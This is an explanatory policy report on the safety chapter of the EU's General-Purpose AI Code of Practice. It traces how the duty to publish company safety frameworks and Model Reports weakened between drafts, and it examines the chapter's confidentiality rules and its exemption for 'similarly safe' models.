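# The safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and the disclosure of company safety frameworks

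## The AI Act, the Code of Practice and company safety frameworks

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a set of voluntary commitments meant to help companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the European Union comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others. It came out on 10 July 2025 in three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose AI models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few companies with the most advanced models.

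A company that signs the safety chapter must write down how it assesses and limits large-scale risks and give that document to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The company is required to give the public only a summary, and only under certain conditions.

### Which models the law covers

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are familiar cases. The legal definition, in AGORA's copy of the *EU AI Act* (2024), turns on "significant generality" and contains no number. Regulators needed one anyway, and CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the working line as 10²³ floating-point operations of training computation. (A floating-point operation is a single elementary sum or multiplication.)

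A company becomes a "provider" under the Act once it places a model on the EU market under its own name, even if it is based in the US or China. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether for money or free of charge. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point.

The heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. Such harm can affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and can spread through products that other companies build on the model. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure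 directly, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the lower threshold. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would take about a month to perform that many.

Training compute is a crude proxy for risk, and the Act allows for corrections in both directions. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A provider above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission must also adjust the threshold when technical progress makes it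 outdated. Many models had exceeded the threshold by the time the Code appeared. In July 2025, CSET gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples, all of which newer models have long since overtaken.

### What the Act requires of their developers

*Article 55*, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, puts four duties on providers of models with systemic risk, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely:

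- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether these arise from the model's development, its release or its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay.
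- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

None of these duties requires publication. Article 55 provides for disclosure only to the authorities, and it places whatever they obtain, including trade secrets, under the Act's confidentiality rules. The Act does require providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists this duty among those the AI Office now enforces. The Act has no such requirement for risk assessments, so any duty to publish them had to come from the Code.

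The four duties are also very general. A company that reads "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" still doesn't know which tests to run or when it has done enough. *Article 56* has the AI Office "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice that fill in the detail. Such a code should cover at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, including how providers identify systemic risks and how they assess, manage and document them in proportion to their severity and probability. Companies that take part should report regularly to the AI Office on what they have done. This article, too, covers documentation of the risk work but leaves the drafters of the Code to decide whether anyone outside the AI Office should read it.

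### What signing the Code does, legally

Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025, which the drafters missed by about ten weeks. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, endorsed the Code on 1 August, one day before the duties began to apply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* calls these endorsements adequacy decisions. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* accordingly describes the Code as an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance.

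Under Article 55 of the Act, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists (a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request). Only the standard carries a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows it also follows the Act. CSET writes that the Code offers this presumption too, which goes further than Article 55. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, says that adherence to the Code is not in itself conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories still benefit in practice, because the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code promise them a simpler process, with enforcement that concentrates on whether they keep to the Code.

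A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act. Article 55 requires it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. This applies to Meta for all its obligations, because it refused to sign, and to xAI for transparency and copyright, because it signed only the safety chapter. The Code probably still matters to such companies because, as CSET points out, it indicates how much depth and rigour the Commission might expect from an alternative. But only signatories commit to the Code's provisions on publication, so a non-signatory that satisfies the Commission in another way does not have to publish a summary under Article 55.

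### Dates, fines and the 2026 amendments

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* quotes the clause that brought the chapter on general-purpose models into application on that date "with the exception of Article 101", the article on fines. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) calls that year a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office before it gained the power to request information, demand access to models or order recalls. The AI Office gained those powers on schedule on 2 August 2026. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates their first formal use to 24 August.

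Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the AI Act.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the Act intentionally or negligently, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, fails to take a measure the Commission has requested, or withholds access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. Breaking the Code is not a listed ground for a fine, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code into account when it sets the amount. This presumably benefits signatories who kept their commitments, though the article doesn't specify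 whether commitments should raise or lower the fine.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the digital omnibus. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that it was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entering into force three days later. The law drew most attention for postponing the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which cover particular uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves the rules for general-purpose models almost as they were. The 10²⁵ threshold, the four duties, the fines and all three August dates are unchanged.

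The omnibus rewrote one paragraph of Article 56. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, a task the AI Office and the Board previously shared. The omnibus also removed a sentence, preserved at artificialintelligenceact.eu, that let the Commission approve a code and give it "a general validity within the Union". The Act never specified what general validity would have meant for a company that had not signed, but such approval was the most obvious way the Code might have become more than voluntary. The Commission can still set common rules of its own if the AI Office finds a code inadequate.

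The amendments also give the AI Office sole charge of many AI products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. A new clause requires that the Office have adequate resources for enforcement. This matters for disclosure because a system that relies on confidential reports to a regulator works only if the regulator has staff to read them.

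### What a safety framework is

The central document in the safety chapter is the Safety and Security Framework (the Framework), a company's standing account of how it assesses systemic risks, which levels of risk it accepts and which safeguards it applies. In a separate Model Report, the company applies the Framework to one model and explains why it judges that model's risks acceptable.

In most frameworks, the company's main promise is that if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous capability, it will not release the model, or in some cases even continue developing it, without a specified safeguard. In Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, for example, the capability threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model at that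 level needed stronger filters against dangerous answers and tighter security against theft. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on those protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's overview, the Code requires a company's Framework to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and to describe the safeguards for each tier. The Framework must also give the company's estimate of when its models will pass the highest tier they have already reached. It must set out who inside the company is responsible for what, how outside input, including from governments, affects decisions to develop and release models, and what will trigger tests between full assessments.

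The company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET sees value in committing to a threshold in advance, because the company then cannot quietly change it when a launch is near. That is a fair argument, but it depends on somebody outside the company knowing what the original threshold was.

### From voluntary policies to the Seoul commitments

Companies wrote documents of this kind before any law required them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on its website in September 2023, and OpenAI did the same with a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December.

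In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured similar promises from sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. In these Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised to disclose publicly how it carried out its commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk or divulge sensitive commercial information" to a degree "disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still give "trusted actors", such as their home governments, any material too sensitive for the public.

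The exception is broad, and each company decides for itself when it applies. The provision for home governments was also of little use to the EU, since Mistral was the only one of the sixteen companies based there. Still, the default agreed at Seoul was publication, and companies needed a reason to withhold information.

There are decent reasons for secrecy. A precise account of how a company tests for weapons-related knowledge, or of what its filters catch, could help somebody get round them, and it would interest competitors. A regulator can examine such material in confidence, but it may be slow or short of staff, and outside researchers who never see a company's thresholds can't tell whether they are too lax or whether the company has kept to them. Within weeks of publication, CSET argued that the final Code's limited disclosure significantly reduces public scrutiny. The Code's drafters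 had to decide whether the AI Office, the public or both should see a company's Framework and its Model Reports, and in how much detail.

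## How the duty to publish changed between November 2024 and July 2025

The AI Office appointed the Code's thirteen authors as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered systemic risk. The governance group, led by Marietje Schaake, a Dutch former member of the European Parliament, covered the publication of safety documents.

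The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. They could comment in writing on each draft. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025), in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, count 354 submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. Companies that develop general-purpose models had separate workshops with the drafters, including one on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft came out.

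The drafts came out on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, and the second and third each weakened the duty to publish.

### The first two drafts

The first draft was probably the strictest. It seems to have called for publication of the Model Reports themselves, with less room to withhold business secrets, judging by the changes explained in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). Providers had told the drafters that publishing Model Reports was "overly burdensome" and went beyond the Act. In response, the second draft let companies remove sensitive commercial information where publishing it would do society little good. It also clarified that a model card or system card, which developers usually release at launch to describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, could stand in for a shortened Model Report.

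The remaining duty to publish was still firm. Under Commitment 21 of the second draft, signatories promised "at a minimum" to publish "their Framework and their Model Reports or similar documents". They could redact a passage if publishing it would "substantially increase systemic risk", for example by helping somebody defeat a safeguard, or commercial information if publishing it would do harm "disproportionate to the societal benefit".

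The drafters seem to have taken that last test from the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which use the same words. They made the exception for risk slightly stricter, since the Seoul commitments let a company withhold anything that would "increase risk", while the draft required the increase to be substantial and the risk systemic. The second draft also required companies to give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of any confirmed update. The Office could then have compared the two versions and asked why a passage was missing, which no EU body could do under the Seoul commitments.

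The drafters also proposed deadlines as "potential key performance indicators", provisional measures of whether a company had kept a commitment. A company would publish a new or updated Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of the model's release on the EU market.

The indicator with the five-day deadline covered the Model Report, but the commitment itself accepted "similar documents", so a company could argue that its usual system card was enough. Developers decide what goes into a system card, whereas the drafters were prescribing the contents of the Model Report, including the results of the risk assessment, the reasons for releasing the model and any assessment by outsiders.

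They explained that the science of assessing and reducing systemic risks was still very young, and that they hoped publishing the documents would help outside researchers and the public understand and mitigate those risks.

### The third draft

In March 2025 the drafters replaced this duty with a conditional one. Under Commitment II.16 of the third draft, signatories would publish "information relevant to the public understanding of systemic risks", but only "where necessary to effectively enable assessment and mitigation" of those risks. Measure II.16.1 set the extent and conditions of publication.

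Commitment II.16 no longer names the Framework or the Model Report. More importantly, it requires publication only if there is a reason for it, whereas under the second draft a company needed a reason to keep a passage secret. The commitment doesn't specify who decides whether there is a reason to publish. That would probably be the company, at least at first, and a company that prefers secrecy can easily conclude that publication isn't necessary.

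The drafters also dropped the performance indicators from the whole Code, including those in which they had put the deadlines for publication.

In the separate transparency section, which covers technical documentation for general-purpose models of all kinds, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was no more demanding and only encouraged companies to consider publishing their documentation. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in three of the four working groups, told the AI Office that the draft requirements moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Still, when the final text was about to come out in July, campaigners asked for a return to the third draft.

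### The first ten days of July 2025

On 3 July the Commission presented the main changes in the final text to participants at an online meeting. An open letter followed the next day. Its first signatories were six organisations, including the European Writers' Council, SaferAI and The Future Society, and four individual experts. They protested against "the deletion of public transparency provisions". They said the Commission had told the meeting that such provisions had no legal basis in the AI Act, and they asked it to restore the clause from either the second or the third draft. The European Writers' Council's *Code of Practice* (2025) reproduces the letter in full.

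*Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025), published by the news service MLex on Monday 7 July, gives a milder description. It summarises what seems to be the same letter and refers to transparency measures "that have been limited in the final iteration".

On 9 July, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament had also sent the Commission written questions about the "last-minute removal of key areas", with public transparency as an example. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names five members of the group, including Axel Voss of the centre-right, the Greens Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak, and Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament. The group also asked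 why nobody had consulted Parliament about the changes when most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, and its safety chapter contained a duty to publish. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports when needed. They are exempt for "similarly safe or safer" models, meaning those they judge no riskier than an accepted reference model.

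It is unclear whether Measure 10.2 was already in the text that the Commission presented on 3 July. If "deletion" and "removal" were accurate, the drafters must have put a duty back within a week, and the protest worked. If "limited" was accurate, the campaigners were objecting to more or less the text that was published. The second explanation seems somewhat more likely, because providers reportedly had a complete final draft before publication, which left little time to add a measure. The letter's signatories were also reacting to a presentation, and may have described the change from full documents to conditional summaries as a deletion. But MLex's "limited" comes from a short summary, and the members of Parliament were still complaining of a removal the day before publication.

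### Was publication too burdensome?

The objection that the drafters recorded in December 2024 was about Model Reports. It is much weaker for Frameworks, because a company maintains only one, and the developers that signed the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish theirs. The drafters nevertheless made publication conditional for both kinds of document.

The burden is greater for Model Reports. The signatories of the European Writers' Council letter argued that it was minor, since companies must write the reports for the AI Office anyway and publication "does not require producing any additional information". But even with no new writing, somebody has to go through a long technical document and decide, passage by passage, what would help an attacker or a competitor. Under the second draft's indicators, a company would have had five days after launch to publish the result, though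 it could have begun the review earlier. Developers who publish detailed system cards already do much of this work. The burden was therefore probably manageable, and companies had a stronger reason to resist publication because of what the documents might reveal.

As a fallback, the letter's signatories proposed that companies give the documents to anyone who asked instead of posting them online. They noted that the effect would be similar, because recipients could raise their concerns publicly, so the fallback would have done little to reassure a company worried about its secrets.

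### Does the Act allow it?

Providers were right that the Act requires them to publish a summary of their training content but not their risk assessments. That doesn't rule out a code of practice that goes further, since Article 56 sets only a minimum for its contents and no company has to sign. Providers could fairly reply that refusing to sign has a disadvantage. Companies sign the Code mainly to make compliance simpler and more certain, and if it adds duties that Parliament and the member states never agreed on, they must accept those duties or give up that benefit. This is a reasonable argument for keeping additions modest and close to the Act's own duties, but it doesn't show that the Act forbids them.

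The letter's signatories went further, claiming that the Act and the EU treaties give publication "a clear legal basis". Some of their evidence is weak. They cited Article 1 of the Act, which sets out the aim of trustworthy AI, and a treaty article on consumers' "right to information". Both state general aims and give companies no specific duties. They also cited Article 95, under which codes should include elements of the EU's ethical guidelines and promote AI literacy. But that article covers voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems, which are separate from the codes of practice for general-purpose models in Article 56.

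The signatories' best argument rests on Article 56, under which a code should cover measures for assessing and managing systemic risks, "including the documentation thereof", in proportion to those risks. They argued that publication is such a measure because people who read a company's Framework and Model Reports can find flaws in its risk assessment early, develop further safeguards and prepare defences against whatever risk remains. If so, publication helps fulfil Article 55's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks and needs no separate legal basis.

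The argument then depends on whether confidential reports to the AI Office would work as well as publication. The signatories said they would not, because only publication tells citizens about risks that companies' models expose them to without their consent. Confidential reports plainly cannot inform citizens, but whether they would reduce risk as well as publication depends on how many mistakes outsiders would catch that the AI Office would miss. The letter gives no examples of such mistakes, and there was little experience to draw on in 2025.

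This reasoning may also explain the third draft's "where necessary". The drafters asked for publication only where it helps to assess or mitigate systemic risk, which tied it to a duty already in the Act. This largely meets the legal objection, but companies can interpret the condition in their own favour. The final Code kept a similar conditional duty, so the Commission presumably thought that at least some duties to publish safety documents had a legal basis, despite what it told the meeting on 3 July.

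### What Microsoft and Google sent to Berlin

The drafters' note of December 2024 doesn't name the providers that objected. The German parliament's lobbying register holds some of the papers that the companies sent to ministries in Berlin. Two unsigned papers there, one on the second draft of the Code and one on the third, are Microsoft's. Microsoft's register entry, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024), shows that its German subsidiary sent them to the economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

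Microsoft's two papers on the drafts contain no objection to publishing Frameworks or Model Reports. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* (2025), Microsoft feared that the technical documentation for the AI Office and for companies building on a model would expose trade secrets, such as how the model's architecture departs from standard practice. It also objected to the six-monthly reports on whether a company's Framework was adequate and whether the company was following it, calling them redundant paperwork that would take time away from safety research. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it repeated the concern about trade secrets and asked for a shorter and simpler Code. By then publication was already conditional, so Microsoft had less reason to object to it.

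Microsoft's silence is only weak evidence that it didn't mind publication. Its paper on the second draft is two pages long, and the company sent the ministry a ten-page paper on the same day. Google's entry in the register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024), lists six papers to German ministries and members of parliament. Google sent one of them, which is 102 pages long, to the economy ministry on 15 January 2025, the last day for comments on the second draft.

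### Fundamental rights, outside testers and access to the drafters

Critics thought the Code had also become weaker in areas other than publication. After the third draft, seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to the Commission about risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries* quotes their complaint that assessing and mitigating various such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the Code's safeguards were "considerably diluted from the first draft" and that it covered a narrower range of risks. Benifei told Andrews in July that the members of Parliament had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text.

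Another dispute was over independent testing, which matters more if the public can't read the company's own results. The third draft required signatories to obtain an independent external assessment before placing a model on the market, unless the model could "be deemed sufficiently safe". The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, stated in the German parliament's lobbying register that it wanted mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. In its paper on the third draft, Microsoft asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. It argued that qualified testers were scarce and that Recital 114 of the Act, part of its explanatory preamble, lets providers choose between internal and external testing. Microsoft would have encouraged outside assessment only if a model posed more risk than existing ones, qualified assessors were available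 and the provider lacked the expertise to assess the model itself, which would be true of few large developers.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, concluded that the companies had privileged access to the drafting. The official record supports this at least as far as the format of the meetings is concerned. In *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the European Commission promised providers dedicated workshops for the last round, but said only that the chairs "plan to invite" civil society groups to additional ones. Such meetings are defensible because providers have to carry out the commitments and know best which are impractical.

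It is harder to prove that providers' access changed the text. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters saw the influence of large American technology companies in the third draft and feared that the Code would merely legitimise what they already did. The evidence is better for the first change to the duty to publish, because the drafters wrote that they had revised the clause in response to providers' objections. This doesn't show that the workshops made the difference, since providers, like everyone else, could also object in writing.

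Industry groups remained dissatisfied with the Code. In spring 2025, twelve European digital associations called the third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step" and complained that its reporting duties were still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. When the final text came out, CCIA Europe, which represents large technology companies, acknowledged that the safety measures were more streamlined. But in a press release that Andrews quotes, it objected that the Code remained too prescriptive, went beyond the Act and had got worse on copyright. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry's association, found the final version simpler than the early drafts and closer to the law, but still objected to vague testing duties and too much bureaucracy.

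## What the final text gives the AI Office and what it gives the public

Under the final chapter, the AI Office receives a signatory's safety documents nearly in full and by fixed deadlines. The public may receive summaries of these documents, but the chapter sets no deadline for publishing them.

### What a Framework contains

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists the contents of a Framework in Measure 1.1 of its safety chapter. A Framework covers the company's risk tiers, the safeguards for each, forecasts of when its models will reach the next tier, the role of outside input and the division of responsibilities. The company must also justify its criteria for accepting risks and the points at which it runs lighter tests between full assessments, state the assumptions and uncertainties behind its forecasts, and explain how it will update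 the Framework.

Companies must always define tiers for four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For any other systemic risk they identify, they can use different criteria if tiers don't suit it.

The forecasts may be the most useful item for outsiders. If a company expects to have a model within a year that makes large cyberattacks much easier, hospitals and banks would want to know. Competitors would too, which gives the company an obvious reason to leave the forecasts out of a public summary.

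### Updates and the yearly assessment

Measure 1.3 requires companies to keep the Framework up to date. Each new version needs a number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the company changed the Framework. If a company loosens a threshold shortly before a launch, the changelog should show it, at least to readers who have the full document.

The company must also assess the Framework every 12 months, counting from the day it places a model on the market. It must do so earlier if it has reason to believe that the Framework is no longer adequate or that the company is no longer following it, for example after a serious incident or a near miss. The company must assess whether the Framework suits its models, both now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. To assess adherence, it must record every departure from the Framework since the last assessment,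 with the reasons, and plan remedies if a departure might happen again.

The chapter does not require companies to send the AI Office the assessment, although a record of when a company broke its own rules would be especially useful to a regulator. If the assessment leads to an update, the Office automatically receives only the updated Framework and its changelog. It could probably get the assessment itself by asking, since companies must keep records of the key decisions in their risk management so that the Office can request them.

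### What the AI Office receives

Under Measure 1.4, the AI Office gets access to unredacted versions of the Framework and every update within five business days of confirmation. A Framework counts as confirmed once it has all the approvals the company's own procedures require.

The Model Report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security law requires them, and the measure on Frameworks has no such exception.

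A Model Report is much more detailed than a Framework. It includes a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, estimates of each risk, and the results of all relevant tests. It also covers the company's security measures and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. For each relevant test, the company must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, calls this a "really smart idea", because regulators can check that a test was reasonable without demanding all of a company's test material. Campos founded SaferAI, which rates companies' safety frameworks and signed the July 2025 letter on public transparency.

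A company may submit its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report has to contain the reasons for releasing the model and any developments that materially change the risk landscape, such as a new training technique, but it doesn't have to contain the test results. The AI Office may therefore have a company's argument that a model is safe for up to three weeks after launch before it receives most of the evidence.

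A company must also update a Model Report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models. It can skip the six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will follow within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

Companies must give the AI Office further documents on request. Measure 10.1 requires them to keep, for at least ten years after release, detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, its integration into products, its test results and its safeguards. Companies must also report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days of learning of their model's involvement, depending on the harm. The chapter doesn't require them to publish these reports.

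How well the AI Office can use all this depends on its staff. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk rules. Even so, they wanted the Office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They called its existing staff exceptional but "not many", and warned that constant urgent deadlines left nobody to follow developments at the frontier.

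### How confidential the documents are

According to the chapter's recitals, Article 78 of the AI Act covers everything that companies send to the AI Office. That article requires the Commission, and others who help apply the Act, to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain.

Some people outside the AI Office may still see the material. Rules that the European Commission (2025) adopted for the Act's panel of scientific experts let the Office give the panel documents it has requested from a provider. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) requires those experts to follow Article 78's confidentiality rules and lets the Commission dismiss any who fail to protect business secrets.

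The same regulation covers proceedings that may end in a fine. The Commission generally may not disclose business secrets it obtains for these proceedings, but it can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version with the secrets blacked out, and briefly describe each deletion. The regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, even lets the Commission release information over a company's objection if there is an overriding interest in disclosure, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). These provisions would matter to the public only in the rare case that a dispute leads to such proceedings.

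A more ordinary route is the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, which gives any EU citizen, and any person or company based in a member state, a right to request documents that the Commission holds. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. A request for an unredacted Framework would therefore probably fail, at least in part, though the Commission would have to consider the public interest in releasing it.

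It is unclear whether anyone has requested a Model Report this way. In December 2025 a researcher used AsktheEU, a website for sending and publishing requests for EU documents, to ask the Commission for lists of participants, minutes and submissions from the drafting of the Code. The Commission extended its deadline to 29 January 2026, missed it, and on 10 February proposed that the researcher narrow the request to 15 documents. It later sent several batches of attachments. Someone who requested a Model Report soon after a launch could expect a long wait, even if the Commission were willing to release it.

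### What companies have to publish

Measure 10.2 contains the duty to publish, which applies only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This condition governs both whether a company must publish and how much, so a company that accepts that it must publish something can still argue that two pages are enough.

The company must then publish "a summarised version" of its Framework and Model Reports, and of updates to them. The measure requires Model Report summaries to include at least high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safeguards in place. It sets no minimum for Framework summaries. A summary that described a company's general approach but omitted its risk tiers and forecasts would arguably satisfy the wording, although readers could not use it to check whether the company had kept to its limits.

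Companies may also remove material from the summary to keep safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information. The exception for safeguards is hard to object to, but the one for commercial information is broader than in the second draft because companies no longer have to weigh secrecy against the benefit to society. They also don't have to mark or explain their deletions, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

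Campos expected the Code to leave governments better informed but was unsure how much the public would learn. He doubted that companies would publish their risk estimates, because a figure for the chance that somebody uses a model to kill many people would be bad publicity. He was also unsure whether the summaries would include outside testers' reports, which belong in the full Model Report where they exist.

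A company can publish more than the Code requires. Measure 7.7 mentions a publicly accessible link as one way to give the AI Office a Model Report, so a company could meet both its reporting and publication duties with one complete public document.

### Models that are exempt

Under Measure 10.2, a company does not have to publish a summary of a Model Report if the model is "similarly safe or safer", or a summary of its Framework if all its models meet that description.

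The test, set out in Appendix 2, compares the new model with a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have passed the chapter's full risk assessment, with its Model Report already submitted to the AI Office. The company must also know the reference model well. Its own models are presumed to meet this condition. For another company's model, it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, so in practice most companies will use one of their own models as the reference. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

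The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the model materially riskier.

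The exemption makes most sense for the smaller models that companies release alongside a flagship. Campos gives the example of Anthropic, which would have little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku if it showed that its largest model, Opus, is safe and applied similar safeguards to the other two. A new flagship would normally not qualify because it scores higher than its predecessors. A company can claim the exemption for its Framework only if all its models qualify, which will be hard for a company that keeps releasing more capable ones.

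The exemption has two weak points. A model that passes the test can become the reference for the next one once it has been through a full assessment itself, so a series of minor gains could add up to a substantial one. The comparison also applies to one systemic risk at a time, and Measure 10.2, unlike the measure on six-monthly updates, doesn't specify whether a model must pass for all of them. A company could in theory claim the exemption for a model that is no better at biology than its predecessor but much better at hacking. The AI Office would probably reject that reading because it defeats the exemption's purpose.

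The company applies the test itself and puts its reasoning in the Model Report, where the AI Office can check it but the public can't. If a company releases a model without a summary, outsiders can't tell whether the model was exempt, the company thought publication unnecessary, or the company broke its commitment.

### What "necessary" means

For models that are not exempt, what a company must publish depends almost entirely on what counts as "necessary". The chapter's glossary defines "appropriate" but not "necessary". Measure 10.2, like the third draft, doesn't specify who decides what is necessary, so the company judges first. The AI Office can disagree when it checks whether the company is following the Code.

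A company could argue that publication is never necessary, because it can assess and reduce its risks itself and the AI Office can review the work in private. The European Commission's questions and answers on the Code give this argument some support, stating that the Code neither creates new obligations nor extends those in the Act. The Act does not require companies to publish risk assessments.

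But the text of the chapter supports the opposite reading. The exemptions for similarly safe models would be pointless if publication were never necessary. The glossary also counts the commitment to publish among the "governance mitigations" for systemic risk, so the drafters regarded transparency as one means of reducing risk. In the recitals, signatories accept that the whole chapter should be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate such risks.

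The most plausible reading is probably that companies must publish a summary when outsiders could use it to find flaws in the company's assessment or to prepare for the risk. That would cover most models that are clearly more capable than earlier ones. It would not cover every model, since the words "if and insofar as" would then have no effect. CSET seems to read the measure more narrowly, as requiring a summary only if the model poses more risk than those already on the market and publication is also necessary. On that reading, even a riskier model might not require a summary.

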